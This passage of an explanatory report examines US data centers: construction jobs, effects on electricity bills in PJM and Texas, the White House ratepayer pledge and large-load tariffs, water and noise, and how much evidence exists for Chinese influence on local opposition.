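Food & Water Watch also made a fairer comparison. In the same Virginia records, companies outside the data center industry promised one permanent job for every $322,000 of investment they announced between 2020 and 2025. By that measure, a data center job still took 168 times as much investment. There is little reason to doubt the general size of this gap, since most of the money in a data center goes into machines.

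A town gives up land, power capacity and perhaps tax revenue rather than the $54 million, so jobs per acre or per dollar of tax break would be more useful measures for residents. Some of those figures also look poor. Tech Brew reported that a Microsoft data center in Illinois received a tax break of more than $38 million and created 20 permanent jobs, or $1.9 million per job, and that JPMorgan Chase promised one permanent job in New York in return for nearly $77 million. Most incentive programs that set a minimum require between five and 100 jobs.

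### Careers in the building trades

Construction unions object when people call their members' jobs temporary. Every construction job ends when the building is finished, and electricians make a career by moving from one job to the next. If data centers keep going up within driving distance, the work can last for decades.

Data centers already provide much of the work for building trades unions in some regions. They account for at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of those worked by an electricians' local around Washington, DC, according to union officials quoted in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026). A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania had recruited no apprentices for four years as power plants shut down, but was putting together a class of more than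 200 to meet demand from new plants.

The jobs can also pay well. Fully trained union electricians in central Virginia earn about $39 an hour, or nearly $57 with benefits, according to Greater Richmond Partnership's *Powering data center investment in Central Virginia*. A full year at $39 an hour comes to about $81,000.

Membership figures offer some support. The building trades unions gained 47,198 members in 2025 and took on a record of more than 88,000 new apprentices, according to NABTU, their national federation. But its president, Sean McGarvey, also attributed the growth to power plants and to laws signed by President Joe Biden that subsidized factories and grid projects. Only about a third of commercial construction workers are union members, so many people building data centers may not have the training or benefits the unions describe.

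Companies often build data centers near each other, which also supports the unions' argument. Of the 93 counties in Bahar and Wright's May paper, 47 had more than one large data center, and many got another within two to four years of the first. In those counties, one crew can move from site to site. A rural county with a single campus can offer that crew a few years of work at most, and then the workers continue their careers elsewhere.

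The construction jobs also last only as long as companies keep building. A slowdown would hurt Columbus and northern Virginia most, because so many of their tradespeople now depend on one industry. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, doesn't expect a slowdown soon. He told Levy that if his members refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built."

Other unions are less enthusiastic. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reported that some members of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest labor federation, fear that the AI running in these buildings will one day take their jobs.

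Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, told Levy that communities should bargain instead of giving "a blunt 'no.'" He suggested asking for changes to the plans or millions of dollars for local schools. A town could also ask for apprenticeships for its residents, which would give some of them a trade they could use after the crews left.

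## Do data centers raise neighbors' electricity bills or drain their water?

Data centers have raised electricity costs across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, where generating capacity is scarce and every customer pays the higher price. In most of the country, they don't seem to have raised rates as of 2024 and may have lowered them slightly, though tighter electricity supplies could change that. Whether a data center drains a town's water depends on how it cools its equipment and how much water the town has to spare.

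### How one large customer changes everyone's bill

Part of every electricity bill pays for fuel. Much of the rest pays for power plants, transmission lines and local wires, which cost about the same however much power people use. State regulators usually add a utility's operating expenses to an approved return on that equipment and divide the total among its customers, as Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara explain in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (2026), a Columbia University review that Google's charitable arm helped fund.

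A new customer can raise or lower the rate. Suppose a utility has $1 billion in fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) each year, so its fixed costs come to 10 cents per kWh. A new data center then starts using 2 billion kWh a year, a constant draw of about 230 megawatts.

| Made-up utility | Fixed costs per year | Electricity sold | Fixed cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1 billion | 10 billion kWh | 10 cents |
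| Data center opens, upgrades cost $100 million a year | $1.1 billion | 12 billion kWh | 9.2 cents |
| Data center opens, upgrades cost $300 million a year | $1.3 billion | 12 billion kWh | 10.8 cents |
| Upgrades cost $300 million a year, data center never opens | $1.3 billion | 10 billion kWh | 13 cents |

Rates fall if the upgrades cost less than $200 million a year, because the data center then pays more into the system than it adds in costs. If the upgrades cost more than that, other customers help pay for them.

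The last row shows what happens when a utility builds for a customer who never comes, which is plausible. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that as much as half of the large data centers in the 2026 pipeline might not materialize.

Scarcity also raises bills by increasing the price of electricity from existing plants. In a competitive wholesale market, the grid operator calls on the cheapest plants first, and the last one it needs sets the price for all of them. If a data center's demand requires a more expensive plant, the price rises for every kilowatt-hour sold at that time, including what households use.

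### PJM, where bills have gone up

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. Besides buying electricity, it pays plant owners to promise that their plants will be available when demand peaks. It sets that payment in auctions, normally three years ahead, using a forecast of how much power customers will need.

The auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. It has been $325 or more in the three auctions since, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), which New Jersey's government published. The latest price, $325, is about the level at which PJM proposed in February to keep its price cap, so the price might well have been higher without a cap.

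A jump like that raises existing customers' costs by a much larger percentage than demand grew. Suppose a grid buys 100,000 megawatts at $30 per megawatt per day, for a total of $3 million a day. If demand rises by 5% and the price goes to $270, existing customers pay $27 million a day for the same 100,000 megawatts.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimated that data centers added $23.1 billion to the cost of three auctions, which customers will be paying off through May 2028, according to the trade publication Utility Dive (2026). Data centers have since added $6.3 billion to the cost of a fourth auction. The total is now $29.4 billion, or 46% of everything PJM agreed to pay in the four auctions, the firm's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive.

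Most of this money is for data centers that didn't exist when PJM held the auctions. Utility Dive reported that data centers not yet built accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction. If the forecast turns out too high, customers will have paid for capacity they never needed.

"This is not something the data centers are actually paying themselves," Bowring said in Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*. Strictly speaking, a data center that is already running pays the same price as anyone else for its own share, but not for the increase it causes in other people's bills.

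The amount is noticeable for a household but not ruinous. In the first seven months of 2026, the data center part of the capacity cost was $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9% of PJM's wholesale price, according to Utility Dive (2026). A home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10.50 a month if the utility passed on exactly that average. This estimate leaves out data centers' effect on the price of the electricity itself and on transmission charges, so the real figure is probably higher. But PJM's total wholesale price rose by about $37 per megawatt-hour in a year, and even if the whole $10.48 were new, it would account for less than a third of that increase.

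Effects on household bills have varied widely within the same electricity market. Maryland and Pennsylvania, where most utilities own no power plants and buy all their capacity, had the country's largest residential rate increases in the year to October 2025, at 18.4% and 17.5%. Dominion Energy's customers in Virginia, the state with the most data centers, saw only minor effects, although the capacity price in Dominion's area rose by 798%. These figures come from an analysis for the utilities' trade group, described in Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. Dominion owns power plants, so it earns back much of what it pays in the capacity auction by selling into it.

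Higher bills are therefore a weaker reason to refuse one particular project. If a town in Pennsylvania turns down a data center and the company builds it in the next county, the town's residents pay the same capacity price and get none of the property tax. They would save money only if enough places refused data centers, or if the project moved to another grid.

Some analysts blame PJM more than the data centers. In *Full of Cold Air*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how many plants it needs. They estimate that the model's errors will have cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells energy data, so it stands to gain from showing that its model is better. Its estimate and the monitor's could both be right, because when capacity is tight, a small change in either demand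 or PJM's count of the supply moves the price a lot. Removing the data centers or correcting the model would each save billions, but those savings partly overlap.

### The rest of the country

Outside PJM, the evidence through 2024 looks more favorable to the industry. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimated in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's electricity rate by about 6%. Two of the three work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which gets much of its money from utilities.

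Companies may pick states where they expect power to stay cheap. To account for this, the paper used old fiber-optic routes in much the same way Alvarez and colleagues did for jobs, but it based the routes on the 1947 interstate highway plan. States with more miles of planned highway got more data centers for reasons that had little to do with recent electricity prices.

The paper makes a more convincing case that data centers didn't raise electricity rates than that they lowered them by 6%. Its simpler comparisons within states found almost no effect. Its estimate from 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large as the one behind the 6% figure, which would put the fall at about 3%. Highways may also have shaped a state's power system in ways beyond what the paper captured by adjusting mainly for population and economic output.

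Other research mostly supports this. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024, and generally rose in states where demand shrank, according to the American Public Power Association. This finding covers all electricity demand, including from factories and new houses. However, a Georgia Tech working paper found that rates rose slightly, on average, after a county got its first data center, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a report by the consultancy E3.

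The next data centers may not be as harmless. Ryan Wiser, who worked on the Berkeley research, says in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (2025) that "it could go either way," and Watten and colleagues list several reasons why the effect could reverse. Manufacturers have a backlog of orders for gas turbines, transformers are hard to get, and tariffs have made solar panels more expensive. All of these raise the cost of new supply, which is the difference between the second and third rows for the made-up utility above.

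Texas may show how data centers affect household electricity costs when they arrive faster than the grid can grow. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled the state's grid in 2030 with all 371 announced data center projects running. Together the projects would draw up to 38.9 gigawatts, while existing demand ranges from about 35 to 85 gigawatts. The modeled increase in household costs was 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in a summer with 2023's weather, or $16.40 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. With the weather of other years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

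About two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and one-third from new transmission lines. Texas probably won't get all 371 projects, but cutting the new demand by three-quarters would lower the wholesale part of the increase only from 1.12 cents to 0.67 cents.

Location made a large difference in the model. Adding 5 gigawatts of demand in Houston, without any new power plants or lines, left 34.5 gigawatt-hours unmet over a season. Adding the same demand in Childress, a small town in the Texas Panhandle, left more than 500 times as much unmet. Power lines to a remote site may not be able to carry enough electricity, even if the land is cheap.

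Data centers are also only one of many things that make electricity more expensive. Residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, after roughly keeping pace with it since 2019. Rivera Rivota and colleagues trace the increases to causes that vary by region, including storm repairs, aging equipment and the price of natural gas. In California, wildfire costs alone add about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than double the increase the Texas model predicts from data centers.

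### Vance's answer and Trump's

When reporters asked Vice President Vance about Trump's post on August 31, he said that "probably 99% of the backlash" had come in places where a data center meant higher electricity bills, ABC News reported. He wanted companies to use the administration's deregulation to build their own power plants. If they were "putting power back into the grid, not taking it out," he said, data centers wouldn't be "that controversial".

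The 99% is far too high, given that only 15% of the opponents Gallup questioned in April mentioned utility bills. Klaus and MacCarthy, whose article the Brookings Institution published, also doubt that fixing the bills would turn opponents into supporters. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, as the article discloses.)

The evidence supports Vance's remedy better than his diagnosis. In Zhou and colleagues' model, letting companies build gas plants beside the data centers reduced the increase in household costs from 1.64 cents to 0.92 cents. Costs still rose because the grid needed about $28 billion of reinforcement to stay reliable if a line failed. If the plants beside data centers cost 50% more than plants elsewhere, the cheapest plan again relied mostly on new transmission.

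A data center that runs entirely off the grid can't raise anyone's bill by buying scarce grid power, although it still competes for gas and turbines. It also can't lower bills, because it pays nothing toward the fixed costs that grid customers share. Vance's version, where the company sends surplus power to the grid, would be better for households if that power is available on the hottest days.

Trump had told Michael Cohen that companies were already building their own power plants, but Axios found that only some were. There doesn't seem to be a reliable public count of the data centers that run on their own power today. SemiAnalysis tracks orders for on-site power equipment, but its data is for paying clients.

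Oracle is one company that fits Trump's description. It has arranged for 2.3 gigawatts of gas generators at several Texas sites and about 1 gigawatt more for a campus in West Texas, because a new grid connection in the state can take an estimated five to seven years. The two contracts' combined capacity is about a twelfth of the demand developers have announced for Texas. These are plans and orders, so many of the generators may not be running yet.

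Other companies mostly buy power that reaches them through the grid. Google has contracted for more than 7,800 megawatts of new generation in Texas, and Microsoft for 7,900 megawatts in the grid region that covers much of the Midwest, according to Power Magazine. These contracts can help neighbors by adding supply. Amazon's deal with the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania does less to relieve a shortage because the plant was already operating. If most data centers were supplying themselves, PJM would have little reason to buy capacity for them.

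Building plants also takes years, as Bedayn and colleagues pointed out, while PJM's customers are paying now.

### What the companies pledged

The administration's main policy on bills is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4. The text, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), contains five commitments:

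- Companies will build, bring or buy new power to meet their needs and pay its full cost.
- They will pay for all the grid upgrades their data centers require.
- They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment set aside for them whether they use it or not.
- They will hire and train local people.
- They will work with grid operators and, when possible, make their backup generators available during shortages.

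The first three commitments, if kept in full, would cover most of the ways a data center can raise bills. The third covers the risk that a planned data center never arrives. The first is harder to judge, because buying power from a plant "additive" to the grid could mean several things. It's also unclear which data centers the pledge covers. Abe Silverman, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, noted that it could mean undoing all the industry's effects on ratepayers or exempting every existing site, according to Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug*.

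On July 23 Trump announced that governors, state legislators, developers and power suppliers were joining the pledge too, the EPA (2026) reported. Twenty-three governors, all Republicans, signed an addendum promising to carry it out "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". Greg Abbott of Texas signed, and less than two weeks later he paused new projects in his state for his audit. The governors of Virginia and Pennsylvania did not sign, although PJM serves both states.

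The White House says the pledge now has more than 300 supporting organizations, which deliver or oversee roughly 80% of the power that American homes and businesses use. It cites these figures in answer to skeptics, including The Wall Street Journal, who doubted that anyone could enforce the pledge. But more signatures don't create a penalty for breaking it, and Engadget's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* described the expanded version as non-binding. Power Magazine noted that the original had no independent audits, penalties or agreed way to work out whether a company had paid enough.

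Trump also proclaimed in the Federal Register that the commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States" (Trump, 2026). The proclamation gives households no grounds to sue if their bills go up. State utility commissions set retail rates, so the pledge protects customers only where a commission or legislature turns it into rules. By July, only some states had made parts of it law or regulation, according to Klaus and MacCarthy.

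### How large-load tariffs work

Large-load tariffs are the rules that can bind a company. Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising* found that the pledge largely copies tariffs that utilities had already adopted or proposed. In November 2025, a database cited by Power Magazine listed 66 such tariffs and service rules in 34 states, and regulators had approved 36 of them.

Under Virginia's rules, customers that need 25 megawatts or more must sign a contract for at least 14 years, put up collateral, and pay at least 85% of the contracted cost of transmission and distribution and 60% of the cost of generation, however little power they use. A data center that reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 40 still pays for 85 megawatts of transmission and distribution and 60 of generation. Other customers may have to cover the remaining 15 megawatts of transmission and distribution and 40 of generation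 unless the utility can sell that capacity to someone else.

Ohio now requires large customers to pay upfront and reimburse the utility for all construction costs. Indiana regulators approved a deal with Amazon that is projected to save a utility's customers about $1 billion over 15 years. Other states have done less. Georgia's legislature considered but didn't pass a bill to stop utilities from charging ordinary customers for data centers' costs. Texas lawmakers rejected separate tariffs but required data centers to pay upfront for their connections.

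These tariffs work best for expenses that regulators can trace to one customer, such as the cost of a substation. They don't automatically cover the higher wholesale price that everyone pays when power is scarce, which made up two-thirds of the increase in the Texas model. Bowring says companies in PJM can't keep the pledge under the current rules, because everyone in an area pays the same capacity price. A company could still compensate other customers separately. Anthropic, which did not sign the pledge, promised in February to cover price increases caused by its demand where new supply isn't yet available. It was still working out what to do about data centers it leases.

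Bowring wants PJM to hold a separate auction for data centers that don't bring their own power, so that they alone pay for the new plants they need. PJM has proposed a different special auction to fill the shortfall, but acknowledged that its plan will work only if states keep costs from being shifted to their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its regular December auction until it takes data centers out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

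### Water

Evaporating water is a cheap way to remove a data center's heat. In a typical system, warm water from the building flows through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and cools the rest. The town can't treat and reuse the water that evaporates.

Each liter of water that evaporates carries away about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A data center drawing 100 megawatts that removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 3.6 million liters, or 950,000 gallons, a day, roughly what 10,000 Americans use at home. Operators also flush out some water to stop minerals from building up. Many sites use much less water over a year because they cool with outside air in mild weather.

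A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid past the chips through sealed pipes, which need filling once and topping up occasionally. But the loop only carries heat out of the computer room, and other equipment has to remove it from the building. If that equipment is a cooling tower, the site still evaporates water. Water use falls close to zero only if fans or refrigeration equipment remove the heat instead, so a developer who promises a closed loop hasn't yet said how much water the site will use.

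Cooling a data center without evaporating water takes more electricity. Engineers compare sites by dividing each site's total power use by the power its computers use. Google reports an average of 1.09, compared with 1.56 for the industry, according to Power Magazine. If dry cooling raised a site's ratio from 1.1 to 1.25, a data center with 100 megawatts of computers would need another 15 megawatts. The extra demand would be greatest on hot afternoons, when capacity is scarcest. Dry cooling can therefore save a town's water while adding slightly to bills across the region. If the extra power comes from a plant with cooling towers, some of the evaporation moves to that plant.

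National totals are a poor guide to whether a particular town should worry. Data centers use far less water than American farms do, but a new campus may still draw on the same aquifer as a neighbor's well. The 950,000 gallons in the example would add about 1% in a city that supplies 100 million gallons a day, but nearly two-thirds in a town that supplies 1.5 million. Evaporative systems also need the most water in hot, dry weather, when lawns and crops do too, so the highest daily use matters more to a small water system than the yearly average.

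Companies don't always describe their water use clearly enough for residents to judge it. According to Power Magazine, OpenAI said that closed-loop cooling at its site in Abilene, Texas, uses about half the water the city uses in a single day. That amount would be trivial over a year but enormous if the site used it every day. The closed loop makes the yearly reading much more likely, but a city council would want the company to confirm it in writing.

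Trump wrote in July that data centers must pay for their own water. That would solve part of the problem, since a company can pay for pipes, treatment plants or recycled wastewater. But if an aquifer's water level is already falling, paying the town for each gallon won't stop the neighbors' wells from going dry. The pledge contains no commitment on water, though OpenAI separately promised at least $175 million for local infrastructure and water restoration in Wisconsin.

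### Noise and polluted air

Cooling fans run day and night, and people nearby may hear a constant hum. Dry cooling saves water but generally needs more fans, so it can be louder unless the developer buys quieter equipment, builds sound walls or puts the fans farther from houses.

On-site power adds to both problems because gas turbines and engines make noise and emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. When a company builds its own plant, as Vance recommended, this may spare the region higher bills, but the exhaust reaches the people next door. The administration has made these plants easier to build. In September 2025 the EPA issued guidance that would let developers pour foundations and put up steel frames and outer walls before getting an air permit. Three environmental groups objected that the agency had no legal authority to allow this.

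Most large data centers also keep backup generators, usually diesel, which normally run only during tests and power cuts. The companies have promised to make them available during shortages, which could help prevent blackouts but would also mean running more diesel engines near homes, often on hot days when the air is already bad.

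## Does China gain when American towns refuse data centers?

China could gain if local opposition slowed the overall growth of American computing power. One town's refusal probably helps China much less, because the developer can often build somewhere else. People in China have used fake social media accounts to stir up the opposition, but their posts got almost no attention, and there is little evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

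### Who blamed China

Trump's post said only that China was happy about the opposition. He went a little further ten days later, on September 10, when Laura Ingraham of Fox News asked him why people didn't want data centers in their backyards. He replied that "a lot of people say that it's a China PR thing". Tuquero (2026), in *Did Chinese influence shape US opposition to data centers?*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, treated this as an attempt to discredit the opposition. The remark was vague, since Trump attributed the idea to other people. His answer in June, which the Washington Examiner reported as a denial, had also been vague.

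Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was much more definite, telling Fox Business in May that any place trying to build data centers was "getting bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda", which he called "geotargeted", or aimed at particular locations. He has also blamed "foreign source dark money". If geotargeted propaganda were working, people near proposed sites should be more hostile to data centers than people elsewhere. Pew has found that living near an existing or planned site makes little difference to people's views.

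Kevin O'Leary, a television investor backing a $100 billion data center project in Utah, claimed that Chinese entities were funding national groups that oppose such projects. Experts told Fortune there was little evidence for this. Republicans in Congress asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing on the claim in June. In September, two House Republicans asked environmental groups for information about foreign funding.

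### The fake accounts

The best-documented attempt came to light in June. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts whose users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments among its clients. They wrote their instructions in Chinese and asked for short comments and images, mostly in English, while posing as ordinary Americans. In one case they asked ChatGPT to turn a real newspaper's reporting on a grid operator's capacity auction into comic strips with the message that households were paying for AI's electricity. Fake accounts then posted the material on X, next to links to real news stories.

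The operators also asked ChatGPT to edit a work report on using Facebook, which discussed inventing believable people with everyday lives, buying advertisements and keeping backup accounts in case Facebook removed the first ones. But OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout", meaning it found no sign that the campaign had spread much beyond its own accounts.

On August 27, four days before Trump's post, X announced it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. Only about 200 of them had posted about AI and energy policy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). One of the stories they promoted came from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site.

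Darren Linvill, who co-directs a center at Clemson University that studies online disinformation, then searched an archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts that had received no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said.

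That claim goes a little further than his evidence supports, since people can read a post without responding to it, and a search for one hashtag could have missed many of the 200 accounts. His main point still looks right. X's announcement about the bots had 3.2 million views by September 1, so it reached far more people than the bots' own posts did.

OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in its June report. DiResta, who used to study such campaigns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, thinks X and OpenAI found at least part of the same network (*Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*). If she is right, X's announcement adds detail about a campaign already known in June and shouldn't count as evidence of a separate one.

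The complaint the bots repeated was also fairly accurate. Several of their posts linked to local coverage of a PJM auction in which the capacity price hit its cap, and PJM's market monitor blames data centers for billions of dollars of those costs. Americans in the region would have had the same reason to be angry even if X had removed every fake account.

DiResta's rule is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." In 2022 the Observatory and the Atlantic Council's research lab analyzed six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted that year's midterms on Twitter, as X was then called. The networks posted 705,864 tweets, and 84% of them got no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements, though, so an occasional post can attract attention. Twitter had given outside researchers the data for this analysis. X has told the public much less about the 2026 network,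 including about what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

It's also unclear how closely the Chinese government was involved. A platform may be able to tell that accounts operate from China, but DiResta points out that this doesn't always show who runs them or who gave the orders. OpenAI's description of a contractor with provincial clients is the most specific evidence so far, and it falls well short of showing a plan by China's national leaders.

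OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns X, both depend on data centers for their AI businesses, so they have an interest in publicizing Chinese interference. OpenAI's finding that the interference had little impact is more believable for that reason, because a successful campaign would have given the industry a better argument.

### Foreign money and state media

Power the Future, an American energy advocacy group, claimed in April that the Sierra Club was under investigation for secretly taking Chinese and Russian money. PolitiFact found no evidence that anyone had formally investigated or charged the club, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). A Washington Examiner opinion piece based on the group's work, *Don’t let China sabotage our future with AI data center fearmongering*, suggested only that Chinese state-linked outlets "may have helped fund and amplify" American activism.

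In a release carried by the Grant County Beat, Power the Future also argued that more than 300 bills in over 30 states within six weeks showed coordination "far beyond local opposition". But those were the first six weeks of the year, when most legislatures begin their sessions, and legislators often copy bills from other states. National groups do coordinate some of the opposition. Fortune reported that Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups, which can be explained without the involvement of a foreign government.

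The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly promotes the crypto industry, made a more detailed case in May. Its *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) accuses Chinese and Russian state media, a network of nonprofits with ties to China, and European billionaires of working against American AI.

The claim about state media is easy to verify because the outlets publish under their own names. In October 2025 the Chinese broadcaster CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for a jump in American energy prices, and in March the newspaper China Daily ran a similar story. Meanwhile, according to the institute, China subsidizes up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers. The coverage is good evidence that Chinese state media like the story, but Linvill told PolitiFact that they put most of their effort into praising Chinese AI and much less into opposing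 American data centers.

The nonprofit network gets its money mainly from Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai, who gave six US nonprofits about $278 million between 2017 and 2023. Organizations in his network have supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an antiwar group that campaigns against data centers. But much of the institute's other evidence about the network concerns American limits on chip exports to China, and people can oppose those limits without trying to stop data centers. According to the institute, prosecutors had not charged any group in the network with acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Several groups named in the report denied taking Chinese money, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

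The billionaires are Swiss and British. Their foundations and others have given American advocacy groups more than $2 billion, but most of that has nothing to do with data centers. The American Energy Institute found that 12 groups opposing data centers had received more than $39 million from foreign donors, but that figure covers the groups' funding in general, not just their work on data centers. The Bitcoin Policy Institute ties one of the foundations to China because the foundation funds efforts to reduce emissions from Chinese construction projects abroad. That only weakly connects China to a zoning dispute in Virginia.

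### Whether any of it worked

Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Anatomy of a Psy-op* lists 21 campaigns in 14 states by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small far-left party. It connects them with ten moratoriums, one ban, four scrapped projects and about $23.6 billion in stalled investment. The alleged link to China is Singham, who funds groups that share leaders with the party.

Data Center Watch had counted 833 active opposition groups by the end of March, so 21 campaigns are a small part of the movement. The party may also have joined fights that residents were already winning. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that such groups helped block data centers in one or two places, but says they did it "with the help of lots of angry locals".

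To show an effect, researchers would need to compare places where the party or the bots were active with similar places where they weren't, and check whether opinion changed more or councils refused data centers more often. Nobody seems to have done this. The timing of the bots' posts doesn't suggest much of an effect. The posts Linvill found are from January, and X suspended the accounts after two or three posts each. Annenberg's surveys show opposition rising by 12 points later, between early spring and summer.

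Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations told PolitiFact that foreign actors were exploiting the debate rather than manufacturing it, and that "evidence of an attempt is not evidence of success." Sam Lyman, the institute's author, mostly agrees about where the movement came from. He told the Washington Free Beacon, for its article *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*, that China had magnified anger in "what is otherwise an organic opposition movement". The disagreement is about how much China magnified that anger, and so far nobody has measured more than a tiny amount.

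The day after X's announcement, Governor Abbott told Fox News that he hadn't paused data centers in Texas "because of anything said by China", according to Global Times' *Texas governor rejects X's claim of Chinese influence in US data‑center debate* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state tabloid and had an interest in printing the remark, but it fits what Abbott had said days earlier. He said then that data center companies "dug their own grave" by failing to win over communities, as Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott* (2026) reported. A politician is unlikely to admit that foreign propaganda influenced him. Still, Abbott had promoted the industry a few months before and had no obvious reason to protect China.

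### Computing power and the race with China

Trump could be right that China benefits, even if Chinese bots had posted nothing. AI companies use computing power to train models, run the experiments that lead to better ones, and serve their users, so a country with more computing power can do more of all three at once. Fox News reported that Power the Future makes this argument and adds that the same infrastructure processes intelligence data. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and reap the economic and military benefits.

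American export controls limit China's access to the best AI chips, and Lyman says this has kept China from building data centers as quickly or on as large a scale as the United States. American companies can buy the chips but have trouble finding sites with enough electricity, which is much less of a problem in China. According to government figures, China added roughly 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added about 50. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce less electricity over a year than the same capacity of gas or nuclear, but the gap is still very large.

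If Chinese companies learned to make enough good chips, they could put them to use quickly, while American companies might still be waiting for permits, turbines and power lines. On this argument, the American lead depends on a chip advantage that may not last, and local disputes that delay American data centers give China more time to catch up.

Epoch AI estimated that lead in 2025. About three-quarters of the computing performance in the AI supercomputers it tracked was in the United States and about 15% was in China, a ratio of five to one. The estimate is more than a year old and covers only a fraction of the world's AI chips. Chinese owners also disclose less about their chips, so the true ratio could be quite different.

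If the American lead in capacity is roughly five to one, local refusals would have to be very effective to erase it. Even if they permanently removed a fifth of American capacity and China's stayed the same, the ratio would still be four to one. A much faster Chinese buildout would shrink the lead more, and refusals would then narrow it further. In either case, any one town would have a tiny effect.

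More efficient AI methods can help China keep up, but they don't make data centers unimportant, because whoever has the most chips can use the same methods on a larger scale. Some people doubt that computing power matters so much. Xue Lan, who advises China's government on AI, argued on CGTN in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that innovation can outpace computing power, though he has a reason to play down his country's shortage of chips.

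The China argument is strongest against a national moratorium, because a developer who couldn't build in any state would have to cancel, wait or go abroad. A developer turned down by one town can still look elsewhere in the country. Two Democratic senators used the China argument against a moratorium bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Mark Warner of Virginia called the bill "idiocy", and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called it "China First", the Bitcoin Policy Institute reports.

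### Where refused projects go

Trump's claim that "plenty of other places" want data centers matters here, because the national loss depends on what the developer does next. In a made-up example, companies plan ten campuses of 1 gigawatt each, all due to open on the same day, and four towns refuse theirs. Over the next five years, the ten campuses would have provided 50 gigawatt-years of computing. (A gigawatt-year is one gigawatt of capacity running for a year.)

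| What happens to the four refused campuses | Capacity lost in the United States over five years | Capacity lost to the companies |
|---|---|---|
| They open elsewhere in the country, a year late | 4 gigawatt-years (8%) | 4 gigawatt-years (8%) |
| They open abroad, a year late | 20 gigawatt-years (40%) | 4 gigawatt-years (8%) |
| They never open | 20 gigawatt-years (40%) | 20 gigawatt-years (40%) |

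If the data centers go abroad, the United States loses the taxes, the jobs and some control over the buildings, but American companies can still use the computers. China gains far more if the projects never open than if they move to another country.

The second site may also be farther from power lines or skilled workers. In the Texas grid model, a remote town could be a far worse place for a large data center than Houston. But companies can often send the chips ordered for a refused site to another one that is ready, so the country loses little computing power as long as enough sites have electricity. Refusing a project that already has a grid connection therefore does more harm than refusing one that is still mostly a plan, and many proposed data centers would never open anyway.

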